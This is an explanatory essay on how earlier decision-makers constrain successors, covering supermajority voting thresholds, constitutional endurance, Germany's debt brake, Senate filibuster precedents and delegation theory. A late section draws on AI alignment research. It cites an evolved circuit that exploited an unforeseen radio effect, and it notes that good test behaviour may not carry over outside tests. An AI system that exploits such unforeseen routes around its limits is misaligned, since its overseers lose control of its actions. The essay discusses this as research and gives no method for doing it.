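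For n separate issues, when the favourites are evenly spread, the corresponding limit is 1 − (n/(n + 1))ⁿ, which is 50% for one issue, 56% for two and 58% for three. The limit approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, as the number of issues grows, so 64% is enough for any number of issues. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) presents the result as an extension of the median voter theorem. When voters disagree along a single dimension, the median voter's favourite can defeat any alternative by simple majority. That theorem fails with several dimensions, but under certain conditions no alternative can defeat the average voter's favourite if it needs 64% of the vote to do so.

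If the councillors instead form three tight camps at the corners of the triangle, a budget halfway between two corners is closer to both of those camps than the centre is. That halfway budget wins about two thirds of the votes, so a 64% rule no longer protects the centre.

Even where the conditions hold, the result shows only that the average voter's favourite budget would survive, not that the council would ever adopt it. A 64% rule also protects other budgets. If members disagree only about how much to spend, and their preferred amounts are spread evenly from $0 to $100 million, the rule protects any existing amount between $36 million and $64 million. A predecessor that expects to lose office could therefore set its preferred amount within that range, and its successor would be unable to change it.

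### Rules that would survive their own vote

Voters also need a rule for choosing the threshold, another for choosing that rule, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock noticed this regress and set it aside by assuming unanimous agreement on the constitution. Barberà and Jackson (2004) address it in *Choosing How to Choose* by asking whether a voting rule would survive a vote taken under itself. They call a rule requiring s votes self-stable if, for every other possible threshold, fewer than s voters would prefer that threshold to the current one.

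In their model, voters choose the rule before they know what the proposal will be. Each knows only how likely every voter, including themselves, is to support a change when one comes up. Once everyone knows the proposal, a vote on the rule achieves nothing. If 55 members want a tax cut that needs 67 votes, they also need 67 votes to lower the threshold, and with 67 votes they could pass the tax cut without lowering it.

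In Barberà and Jackson's example, six of ten voters are reformers who support 99% of changes, and the other four are cautious and support 1%. If exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so a reformer has a nearly two-thirds chance of being one of them and would want the change to pass. If only three support it, her chance is slightly below half, so she would want it to fail. Her ideal threshold is therefore four votes. By the same reasoning, a cautious voter's ideal is eight.

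Majority rule, which requires six votes here, would not last, because the six reformers would use it to lower the threshold to four. The four cautious voters could then raise it again. Thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable because neither group has enough votes to change them.

These preferences depend on how voters differ from one another, not on how cautious they are overall. If all ten supported only 1% of changes, they would still be content with majority rule, because in any split vote each of them would probably be in the larger group.

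Some electorates have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson describe five voters, three of whom each support half of all changes. The fourth supports three in eight, and the fifth supports three in sixteen. The first three voters prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. Under a two-vote rule, the fourth and fifth voters can raise the threshold to three. Under a three-vote rule, the first three can lower it to two. Under a four-vote rule, the first four can lower it to three. Everyone would raise a one-vote rule and lower a five-vote rule. If the voters first agreed never to go below a simple majority, the three-vote rule would survive. Barberà and Jackson prove that this restriction always leaves at least one self-stable rule.

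A separate, higher threshold for changing the voting rule solves the problem without fixing the rule forever or making ordinary decisions harder. If the five voters decide ordinary matters by three votes but need four to change that rule, the three who want to lower the threshold are one vote short, and only one person wants to raise it. The group of ten could likewise keep majority rule for ordinary decisions and require seven votes to change it. A seven-vote rule for all decisions would also last, but it would let the cautious minority block every reform.

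If a supermajority rule can be changed with fewer votes than it requires, a group too small to meet the threshold can first lower it and then pass what it wants. In California in 2000, 53.4% of voters were enough to lower the threshold for approving school bonds from two-thirds to 55%.

The threshold for changing a voting rule must be higher for some electorates than for others. If ordinary decisions take a simple majority and changing that rule takes unanimity, the arrangement is always self-stable. Majority rule gives the greatest total satisfaction, so any move away from it makes at least one voter worse off, and that voter can block it. A two-thirds threshold for changing the rule is sometimes too low. In a group of eleven reformers and five cautious voters, the reformers have more than two thirds of the votes and would lower the ordinary threshold below a majority.

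These results assume that people's votes are independent and that each cares equally about getting a change they want and stopping one they oppose. Members of a disciplined party do not vote independently, and Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that some kinds of correlation would undermine the reasoning behind each voter's ideal threshold. The set of voters in their model is also fixed, while real electorates gain and lose members.

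### Voting with later decisions in mind

Messner and Polborn (2004), in *Voting on Majority Rules*, examine an electorate whose members grow older and vote on reforms that cost money now and bring benefits later. Older people tend to oppose these reforms because they have less time to enjoy the benefits, or because they are richer and pay more of the tax. Messner and Polborn find that when people vote on the threshold for future elections, they choose a supermajority.

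Suppose a town's voters are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, nobody dies before 80, and younger voters always like a reform at least as much as older ones do. They are now choosing the threshold for a vote on reforms in ten years. Those over 70 do not expect to be alive for that vote, so they take no part in the choice. The middle voter among the rest is 45 and will be 55 at the vote. She wants reforms to pass only if a 55-year-old would support them. People under 55 will then make up 35/60 of the electorate, so she favours a threshold of about 58%. Of those choosing, the older half want a higher threshold and the younger half want a lower one, so hers wins.

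The 45-year-old may favour reforms today, but she chooses a rule that suits the more cautious person she will become. The rule protects her later self from future voters who are now too young to have a say in the choice. Ana, by contrast, signed a contract to stop her later self from spending her bonus.

People may also reject a change they like because of what it would lead to. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, gives the example of an elite ruling under an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. A far-sighted elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

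Whether the elite refuses the reform depends on how much it cares about the future. Suppose it gets 5 units a year under absolute monarchy, 7 under constitutional monarchy and 3 under democracy. If it accepts the reform and democracy follows a year later, it gets 7 for one year and 3 every year afterwards, instead of 5 every year. It will refuse if it gives each year more than half the weight of the year before, and accept if it gives less.

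The council could get stuck in the same way. Suppose its charter requires 67 votes both to spend the reserve and to change that threshold. Fifty-two members want to spend the reserve on a tax cut. Ten others oppose the tax cut but think every decision should need only a simple majority. Another ten want to lower the threshold to 60 so that urgent repairs can pass more easily, and the other 28 want no change. So 72 members would prefer a 60-vote rule to the existing one. But if 60 votes were also enough to change the rule again, the first two groups, with 62 votes, would lower the threshold to 51, and the tax-cutters would spend the reserve. The ten who want easier repairs foresee this and vote against a change they would otherwise support. They could safely support it if the council lowered the threshold for spending to 60 but kept the threshold for changing the rule at 67.

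## How long entrenched rules last in practice

A two-thirds rule binds a successor only while people follow it, and the voting models assume they will. The fullest evidence on how long people follow such rules comes from whole constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counted 792 constitutions across nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

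The three political scientists first had to decide when a constitution ends. They counted a change as an amendment if it followed the constitution's own amendment procedure, and otherwise as a replacement. The American constitution of 1787 therefore counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation, although the convention had met to revise them. They then estimated the chance that a constitution of a given age would end within the next year. This method can also use constitutions still in force, because each has survived every year up to its present age.

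National constitutions lasted 17 years on average. About 7% ended within two years, half ended within 18, and only 19% lasted 50 years. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. It also fell over time, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, reports that only half last more than 19 years, which is coincidentally the term Jefferson proposed.

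### Easy amendment and long life

Elkins and colleagues think that ambitious leaders are the main threat to a constitution. A president who wants more power than the constitution allows can accept the limit, change it lawfully or discard the whole constitution. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he annulled it in 1937 and issued another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again, and their constitutions survived. If amendment is easy, fewer leaders should need to overthrow a constitution to get what they want.

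The data fit this explanation. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if a court could review laws under them and, in democracies, if voters or an elected convention had ratified them. Coups and defeat in war shortened their lifespans. Long, detailed texts lasted slightly longer than short ones, although the researchers had expected them to fail sooner.

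These results are less encouraging for a predecessor who wants to preserve one particular rule, because a constitution can outlast the rules in it. Brazil, Argentina and Colombia kept their constitutions because they gave up their existing limits on the president's term. Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years. Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's has lasted because it is easy to amend. The original text barred Jews from the kingdom, for example, until parliament removed the ban in 1851.

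### Whether harder procedures mean fewer amendments

The political scientist Donald Lutz tried to measure how hard constitutions are to amend in a 1994 study of 32 countries and the 50 American states. He scored each step in an amendment procedure, giving more points for a two-thirds vote than for a simple majority, and added up the points. Among the countries, only Yugoslavia had a higher total than the United States. Lutz found that countries and states with higher totals amended their constitutions less often, and that longer constitutions received more amendments.

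Later researchers struggled to confirm that constitutions are amended less often when they are harder to amend. Ginsburg and Melton examined 790 constitutions for *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) and found that the formal procedure predicted amendments less well than the rate at which the same country had amended its previous constitution. Higher voting thresholds were even associated with more frequent amendment. They concluded that countries have an "amendment culture", a shared attitude about how desirable it is to amend the constitution, regardless of the specific proposal.

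This conclusion also weakens their earlier result about lifespans. Elkins and colleagues had measured ease of amendment by estimating how often each kind of procedure led to an amendment, with other conditions held equal. If procedures hardly predict amendments, it is unclear what that measure captured, and the difference between 70% and 13% is harder to interpret. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) notes that Ginsburg and Melton acknowledged flaws in their earlier method.

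However, the previous constitution's amendment rate is a crude measure of amendment culture. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that American amendment culture is "fossilized" by this measure, because nobody amended the Articles of Confederation. Yet Americans added ten amendments to the new constitution within three years after it took effect.

*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* offers another explanation for the persistence in amendment rates that Ginsburg and Melton found. Most of the countries it examines kept the same amendment procedure, or one of equal difficulty, when they adopted a new constitution, so amendment rates might have stayed steady because the rules did. An amendment rule can therefore last longer than the constitution that contains it.

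The same work tests Ginsburg and Melton's statistical method on simulated data with known effects. With 100 observations, the method estimated the effect of one procedural step at about 0.1 when the true effect was 0.8, and the effect of the past amendment rate at nearly 1 when it was also 0.8. The simulation shows that the method can hide the influence of formal rules, but not that it did so in Ginsburg and Melton's data. The work's comparison of old and new procedures covers only countries that were democracies in 2013, a much smaller group than Ginsburg and Melton's.

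In *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, Tarabar and Young (2019) measured culture more directly, through surveys of national attitudes, and studied up to 128 constitutions from 54 countries. Individualism and discomfort with uncertainty both helped to predict amendment rates, and once they controlled for these, the previous constitution's amendment rate no longer did. But *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* objects that individualism ought to lower taxes before it affects constitutions, yet more individualistic democracies collect more income tax.

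Similar amendment procedures have worked differently in Norway and Greece. Both countries require a general election between the proposal of an amendment and the final vote, so that voters can have a say. Norway has amended its constitution hundreds of times in two centuries, while Greece has revised its 1975 constitution only four times, partly because it must wait five years between revisions. According to *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, Greek voters rarely think about amendments when they choose a party, and distrust between the parties is the main obstacle to agreement. The counts are hard to compare, though, because the Greek revision of 2001 alone changed dozens of articles.

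Researchers in these studies could not assign amendment rules to countries at random. Suppose the founders of a divided country choose a strict rule because they distrust one another, and ten years later the same distrust leads to a coup that ends the constitution. The data would then link the strict rule to the constitution's early end even if the rule did not contribute to it. Researchers can adjust for wealth, ethnic divisions and past coups, but not for distrust that nobody measured. Also, where amendment is hard, judges may change how the text is interpreted, and a count of amendments does not include those changes.

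### Germany's debt brake

In 2009 Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution. It limited the federal government's structural deficit (its borrowing adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of national income, and later barred the states from any structural borrowing. Article 79(3) of the constitution does not protect the debt brake from amendment, so it can be changed by two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

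In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court enforced the limit by striking down the government's plan to use €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing for climate projects. A year later the governing coalition broke up in a dispute over the budget, which led to an election on 23 February 2025.

Friedrich Merz, whose Christian Democrats won the election, had campaigned to keep the debt brake. Within two weeks he and the Social Democrats agreed to loosen it. They would exempt defence and some other security spending above 1% of national income, create a €500 billion fund for infrastructure, and let the states borrow a little. They also needed the Greens, who secured €100 billion of the fund for climate measures. The three parties together had the necessary two-thirds majority only in the outgoing Bundestag.

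| | Outgoing Bundestag | Newly elected Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 733 | 630 |
| Votes needed for an amendment | 489 | 420 |
| Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens | 520 | 413 |
| Smallest blocking minority | 245 | 211 |
| Alternative for Germany and the Left | 104 | 216 |

In the new chamber, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Left could together block any amendment. The AfD defended the debt brake, while the Left wanted to allow more borrowing but opposed the exemption for military spending. The new chamber might therefore have agreed on an amendment, but the Left could have demanded different terms.

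The AfD, the Left and several individual members asked the Constitutional Court to stop the old chamber from meeting. The court refused, because under the constitution a Bundestag stays in office with full powers until the next one assembles. Other members complained that they had too little time to study the proposals. After weighing the consequences, the court denied them an injunction, because even a temporary ban would have outlasted the old chamber. On 18 March the Bundestag approved the amendment by 512 votes to 206. Three days later the Bundesrat approved it with 53 of its 69 votes, seven more than necessary. The new Bundestag first met on 25 March.

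The outgoing members took away a veto that voters had just given to a new minority. But a large majority of the new chamber wanted the change, as the three parties had won 413 of its seats, seven short of two thirds. The amendment meets the test that Rappaport and McGinnis propose for entrenchment, because reversing it requires the same two-thirds majority as passing it did. A later majority can still choose to borrow less than the amendment permits, but it will need two thirds in both chambers to restore the old limit for its successors.

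### The Senate's sixty votes

The majority in the US Senate found a way to change a supermajority rule without a supermajority. The Senate's written rules require 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most matters, so 41 can block a vote by filibuster. A higher threshold protects the rules themselves, since ending debate on a change to them takes two thirds of those voting.

In November 2013, Republicans were blocking three of President Obama's nominees to an important appeals court. Harry Reid, who led the Democratic majority, claimed that ending debate on nominations took only a simple majority, except for the Supreme Court. The presiding officer correctly applied the rule's text and ruled that it took 60 votes. Reid appealed to the full Senate, which can overturn such a ruling by a simple majority, and it did so by 52 to 48. The Senate has followed that precedent ever since, so a simple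 majority can end debate on these nominations even though the rule's text still requires three fifths.

Republicans complained bitterly, then used the same method. When they failed to get 60 votes to end debate on Neil Gorsuch's nomination in April 2017, they extended the precedent to the Supreme Court, again by 52 votes to 48. In 2019 they cut the time for debating most lower-ranking nominees from 30 hours to two. In September 2025 they voted 53 to 45 to let the Senate consider many nominees as a group, and the next month it confirmed 107 in a single vote.

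In 2025, Republicans also got around the 60-vote rule for some legislation. A 1996 law lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority after limited debate. Republicans wanted to use it to revoke federal permission for California's strict vehicle emission standards. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed with Congress's auditors that the permission was not the kind of rule the law covered. The majority voted to proceed anyway, and in May the Senate revoked the permission by 51 votes to 44.

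Senators have been more reluctant to end the filibuster for ordinary legislation. In January 2022 two Democrats joined the Republicans to defeat an exception for a voting rights bill. When a dispute over spending shut down much of the government in the autumn of 2025, President Trump urged Republican senators to abolish the filibuster. Their leaders refused, and the shutdown ended after 43 days with the 60-vote rule still in place.

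### Why a majority leaves a rule alone

A rule that a majority could easily abolish lasts only if the majority has some reason to keep it. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what that reason could be. Courts are only part of the answer, because a court can hold politicians to a rule only if they respect the court. The political scientist William Riker, whom Levinson cites, doubted that institutions in general are more stable than the decisions they produce, because a majority that dislikes the decisions should also dislike the procedure that produced them.

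People may keep a procedure because they need a settled way to resolve disputes, and fighting over a new one would do harm. The losers of an election may accept the result because the alternative is civil war, and they may also expect to win another time. Levinson suggests that parties which alternate in power tolerate independent courts because each wants protection when it is out of office. The same reasoning could explain why Republican senators kept a filibuster that they expected to need themselves. This explanation works less well for nominations, perhaps because a majority gains a judge for life immediately but is disadvantaged only after it loses an election.

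People also invest in existing arrangements. Political parties organise themselves around an electoral system, and campaign groups hire lawyers because courts have power over the policies they care about. They would have to start again if the system changed, so they defend the one they know. The longer an arrangement lasts, the more they have invested in it.

Some rules last because they create supporters or weaken opponents. American homeowners can deduct mortgage interest from their taxes, and they and their lenders form a powerful lobby for keeping the deduction. A group that gains the right to vote will not vote to give it up. When Congress deregulated the airlines, the industry became less united and so less able to campaign for the old cartel.

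These forces can protect a policy as well as a procedure, but Levinson argues that they usually protect procedures better. He imagines a university department whose members could never agree on any single appointment. They might still defer to an appointments committee, because each side expects some of its candidates to be chosen and nobody can predict all the committee's decisions. A procedure settles many questions, so someone who loses on one has reason to keep supporting it.

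Our council's emergency fund has little of this protection. Its main beneficiaries are the people whose houses will flood next, and they don't yet know who they are, while the people who would gain from a tax cut do. If the council used part of the fund's interest to pay a permanent flood crew, the crew and the residents they had helped might protect the fund better than a voting rule would.

Levinson's account is better at explaining why a rule has lasted than at predicting whether one will. He gives many examples but no measure of how strong each force is, and one can usually find some group that benefits from a surviving rule. The judgeships that the Federalists created in 1801 did not last. The Republicans who replaced them in Congress repealed the law, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into submission. Levinson's account could explain the repeal, since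 the posts were about a year old and few people had come to depend on them, but so could the simpler fact that the Republicans had the votes.

### Rules that nobody tried to change

An entrenched rule can also last because hardly anyone objects to it. The US Constitution has required presidents to be at least 35 since 1789, and no large movement has tried to lower the age. If the rules that provoke serious opposition tend to fall early, most of the old rules that remain will be ones that few people wanted to change, and their age will make entrenchment look stronger than it is.

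Germany's debt brake may be an example. Before 2025, the main parties that wanted to loosen it were the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left, which together had won just under half of the seats in the Bundestag. If members had followed their parties, the rule would have survived even if a simple majority had been enough to change it. The two-thirds requirement may have mattered only at the end, when it gave the Greens bargaining power and made the parties hurry.

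Better evidence comes from cases where a rule stopped a majority from getting what it wanted. In December 2010, a bill offering legal status to many young immigrants had passed the House of Representatives and had the president's support. Senators voted 55 to 41 to end debate on it, but the bill failed because ending debate required 60 votes. Most of those 55 senators belonged to a Democratic majority that could have used Reid's method then, three years before he did, but preferred to lose the bill and keep the rule.

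Even votes like these can be misleading, because people vote differently when they know the threshold, as many British MPs did when they abstained on Boris Johnson's motions for an early election in 2019.

### Contracts, agencies and treaties

A government that doubts its constitution will hold can use other devices, such as long contracts with private companies, but these often change soon after they are signed. J. Luis Guasch, an economist at the World Bank, studied about 1,000 contracts under which companies ran infrastructure in Latin America and the Caribbean between the mid-1980s and 2000. The parties renegotiated more than half of the transport contracts and about three quarters of the water contracts, typically within a few years, although many were meant to last for decades. Companies asked for the changes more often than governments did. A contract may thus stop a later government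 from acting alone, but both sides can still agree to drop terms that the earlier government thought important.

Estimates of how long government agencies last depend heavily on which agencies one counts. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that 148 of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed fifty years later. David Lewis later followed US agencies created after 1946 and found that 62% had gone by 1997. Kaufman's list included many agencies that had already proved durable by 1923, and it left out any that Congress created afterwards and soon abolished. Lewis also found that agencies more insulated from the president tended to last longer. That supports the idea that independence protects an agency, but Congress may have given the most independence to agencies with the strongest backing.

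Countries seldom leave treaties. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,000 multilateral agreements in the six decades after 1945. The selection problem arises here too. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most require little that states would not have done anyway.

Some treaties still bind a country after it leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, lets a member withdraw on a year's notice, but investments made before the withdrawal takes effect stay protected for another 20 years. France, Germany and Poland left in 2023, so investors could bring claims against them until 2043. Those 20 years alone are longer than the average national constitution lasts. In 2024, 26 members of the European Union declared that the 20-year clause does not apply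 to disputes between an EU country and an investor from another EU country. Arbitrators had repeatedly rejected similar arguments, and an investor who wins can try to collect the money in countries that did not sign the declaration.

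## Setting limits for a successor whose judgement cannot be inspected

A government that signs a contract or a treaty knows what it has promised, but a predecessor that leaves a decision open has to rely on its successor's judgement. It might hope to check that judgement by predicting what the successor would do. For example, the council could ask the trustees it plans to appoint how they would respond to a flood, a fire or a fall in tax revenue.

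The trustees will eventually know things that nobody knows at the interview. Even if they followed a written procedure, and only thirty yes-or-no facts could affect their decision, the council would have to identify those facts and then check more than a billion combinations of them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a case where an obvious list would have been incomplete. Bird and Layzell had a program evolve a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. The program turned part of the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that good behaviour in tests is not enough when mistakes could be catastrophic, and that designers also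 need to understand why a system should go on behaving well outside the tests.

A successor is also hard to predict when it is more capable than its predecessor. A chess player facing a much stronger program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves the program will make. If she could predict every move, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discuss AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. They propose the Vingean principle, which says that trust in a successor must not depend on predicting its specific actions. They named it after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write realistically about characters much more intelligent than himself. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, the research institute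 where both men worked, concludes that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors abstractly.

The principle rules out one basis for trust without supplying another. The chess player's confidence comes from the program's record and from knowing that it is built to win. The council may know its trustees' records, but it cannot be sure what they will try to do with the fund.

### Programs that a designer can analyse

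If the successor is a computer program, its predecessor can read every line of it and try to prove that it will behave acceptably. But the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no program can correctly tell, for all programs, which ones will. His theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends on what a program computes and not on how its code is written.

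No program can determine, for every program that might manage the reserve, whether it would ever approve spending more than three quarters of it. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. For any program Q, one could write a manager that first runs Q and then, if Q stops, approves spending the whole reserve. This manager breaks the three-quarters limit if Q stops, and never approves anything if Q runs forever. A program that could check every manager against the limit could therefore determine whether any Q stops, which Turing proved impossible.

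Yudkowsky and Herreshoff replied that a designer does not have to judge every possible program. It can consider only successors it can analyse and reject the rest, even if some of them would have behaved well. Suppose a manager may calculate however it likes for an hour, and a final step then approves the smaller of the amount it proposes and three quarters of the fund. Anyone who reads the final step can see that the manager will stay within the limit, as long as the manager cannot rewrite that step. They do not need to predict its decisions, so the proof respects the Vingean principle.

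But the proof covers only the limit, so the manager could still waste three quarters of the fund. Proving more is difficult, and Löb's theorem makes it harder still if the successor itself acts on proofs.

The reply also assumes that the predecessor designs or chooses its successor. Our council does neither, because voters choose the next council. Nobody can inspect a councillor's reasoning line by line either. The current council can still do something like adding the final step, by limiting what the next council may do, whatever that council's reasons are.

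### Which decisions to allow

Rogoff proposed controlling inflation by appointing a central banker with suitable preferences. Delegation theory is the study of which decisions a predecessor should allow, taking the successor's preferences as given. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) traces the theory to work by the economist Bengt Holmström in 1977. Economists have since applied it to tariffs, regulation and government budgets.

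In the standard model, the successor sees which situation has arisen, while the predecessor knows only how likely each situation is. Their aims also differ somewhat. The predecessor cannot pay or fine the successor based on its choice, and can only set the permitted decisions in advance. The successor then picks the permitted decision it likes best.

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates a simple example that Holmström analysed in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), and the example fits the council's fund well. Let θ be the right share of the fund to spend in a given year, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The next council learns θ but wants to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. The present council never learns θ, and its loss is the square of the difference between θ and the share its successor spends. An error of 20 percentage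 points is therefore four times as bad as an error of 10.

Suppose the present council can only set a cap c on the share that its successor may spend in a year, much as Oregon and California do, and that nobody can repeal the cap. The figures that follow illustrate these assumptions and are not published results.

The next council spends θ + b if the cap allows it, and c otherwise. When θ is below c − b, the cap makes no difference and the loss is b². When θ is higher, the loss is (c − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives an expected loss of

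b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As the cap rises, this changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The loss is smallest where the rate is zero, at c = 1 − b. A council that is unsure of b should average the rate over the possible values, which gives

c = 1 − √E[b²]

where E[b²] is the average of b². The formula holds as long as b is never above c.

If the council knows that b is 0.25, it should set the cap at 75%. The cap then binds whenever θ is above 0.5, and θ averages 0.75 in those years. So the best cap is the share the present council would choose if it knew only that the cap was binding.

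If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the average bias is still 0.25, but the best cap falls to about 65% because squaring gives the larger bias more weight. The table compares the expected losses under these caps with those under other rules.

| What the next council may spend | Bias of 0.25 | Bias of 0 or 0.5, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount, borrowing if the fund is too small | 0.063 | 0.125 |
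| Anything up to the whole fund | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Anything up to the best cap | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| Exactly half the fund | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A loss of 0.042 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 percentage points, and a loss of 0.083 to about 29. When the bias is uncertain, letting the next council spend the whole fund is as bad as fixing its spending at half the fund. The cap does better than both because it lets the council use what it knows in years of low need, when its bias can do only limited harm.

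The value of the successor's knowledge disappears as its bias grows. If the council knows that b is 0.5, the best cap is 50%. The successor always wants to spend at least that much, so it spends exactly half every year and its knowledge of θ makes no difference. Asking the successor what it has seen and promising to act on the answer would not help either. Anesi and Seidmann cite a proof by Melumad and Shibano that no such arrangement does better than choosing the best set of permitted decisions.

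### Commitment and flexibility

A person who expects to be tempted faces the same problem. Ana's contract discouraged her from spending her bonus, but it would also have penalised her for repairing a broken boiler. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask which choices someone like her should leave open. If she knew what she would need in February, she should commit to one amount. If she expected no temptation, she should leave every choice open. Neither solution suits Ana, because she expects both temptation and new information that only she will have. If others could verify that information, the contract could release the money when, for example, an engineer confirmed that the boiler was broken.

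Suppose Ana's bonus is $1,800. If she spends c dollars and saves k, she values the result in January at

θ log c + log k

where θ measures how urgently she will need the money, and every value from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally likely. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before. In February she values the result at θ log c + β log k, and β is 0.8, so she gives her savings only 80% of the weight they had in January. When θ is 1, she spends $1,000 if nothing restrains her, although in January she would have wanted $900. When θ is 1.5, she spends about $1,170 instead of $1,080.

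In January, Ana would never approve of spending more than $1,080, so forbidding larger amounts does her no harm. The best limit is stricter, at $1,000, so she must save at least $800. It restricts her whenever θ is above 1. She would choose to spend $1,000 if she knew in January only that θ would be between 1 and 1.5. With β at 0.5, the weight in her original example, the best rule leaves her no choice, and she must save exactly $900.

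Amador and colleagues prove that some minimum level of saving is always part of the best rule, provided that θ has an upper limit. They also prove that a minimum is all the rule needs if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises to the point where the minimum starts to bind. Here F(θ) is the chance that the urgency is θ or less, and f(θ) is its probability density. Many common distributions meet this condition, and nearly all do if the temptation is weak.

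The condition can fail if greater urgency quickly becomes much less likely. Ana might then benefit from forbidding amounts between $920 and $980, for example. If her need would have led her to spend slightly over $920, she would spend $920 instead, which is better from January's point of view. If it would have led her to spend just under $980, she would spend $980, which is worse. If the density falls steeply enough, the first case is common enough relative to the second to make forbidding the range worthwhile.

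The same mathematics applies to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. Amador and colleagues conclude that a constitution should always limit such a government's spending, and that a simple cap is the best limit under the same condition. This supports the council's cap, but the result depends on knowing how the government's preferences differ from the citizens'.

### Menus with gaps, and less expert successors

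Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a predecessor does best to allow an unbroken range of decisions when the successor's preferences are close enough to the predecessor's. Otherwise, the best range may have gaps. Suppose the fund's treasurer is right on average but reacts too little to how much is needed. She wants to spend 37.5% when nothing is needed and 62.5% when the whole fund is needed, with her preferred share rising steadily in between. If she can choose freely, the expected loss is about 0.047. If she may spend only 25% or 75%, she chooses 75% whenever more than half the fund is needed, and the expected loss falls to about 0.021.

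In a similar case, Anesi and Seidmann describe the concern that jurors who are unsure about a murder charge will compromise by convicting the defendant of a lesser crime. Judges therefore instruct jurors to convict the defendant only of a crime they agree he or she committed. If the evidence could only concern murder, the instruction leaves jurors to choose between a murder conviction and acquittal.

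A menu with gaps can work perfectly when only a few situations are possible. If the council knew that each year would require either the whole fund or none of it, it could allow only those two amounts. A successor with a bias of 0.25 would want to spend 25% in a quiet year, but it would prefer spending nothing to spending everything, so it would make the right choice every time.

Anesi and Seidmann also find that a predecessor may do better with a successor who knows less. Suppose b is 0.2 and θ can again take any value from 0 to 1. If the successor is an expert who sees θ exactly, the best cap is 80% and the expected loss is about 0.029. Now suppose he is an amateur who can tell only whether θ is above or below one half, and the council lets him spend either 25% or 75%. In the lower half, θ averages 0.25, so he wants to spend 45% and chooses 25% as the closer amount. In the upper half he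 chooses 75%. The expected loss falls to about 0.021 because, when θ is below one half, he cannot tell whether it is high enough for him to prefer 75%.

### Where the cap fails

The council's calculation assumes that the council can list every possible value of θ and assign each a probability. If repairing the cracked dam takes 90% of the fund, a cap of 65% leaves the next council 25 points short. In the model, this is a moderate error, but a dam missing a quarter of its repairs may be as likely to fail as one with no repairs.

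Rare, extreme needs can change the best rule completely. Amador and colleagues give an example in which the urgency of public spending has no upper limit, and the chance that it exceeds x times its minimum is 1/x^α. Suppose a government gives public spending twice the weight its citizens do. If α is 2 or more, so that urgency exceeds ten times its minimum in at most 1% of cases, the best rule fixes the level of spending. If α is 1.5, that happens in about 3% of cases, and the best rule sets no limit. A predecessor is unlikely to have seen enough such emergencies to know which case applies.

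A successor might also do something the predecessor did not think to limit. A cap on spending does not stop the next council from lending the whole fund to a property developer or pledging it as security for a stadium. A search for solutions can produce such surprises without any intention to evade a rule, as Bird and Layzell's radio shows.

The council may also be wrong about the bias. Suppose it sets a cap of 75% because it expects a bias of 0.25, but the bias turns out to be 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.109, which is worse than if it had ordered its successor to spend half the fund. If the next council instead always wants to spend 25 points less than the right amount, the cap never binds. The current council would then need to set a minimum, which might have suited the eight states that left their rainy day money untouched from 2008 to 2010.

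In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) asks which rules best protect a predecessor who does not know the successor's preferences. The successor makes several decisions, and Frankel judges each rule by how well it protects the predecessor against the worst preferences the successor might have. The best rule can be a fixed budget, a quota or a requirement to rank the options.

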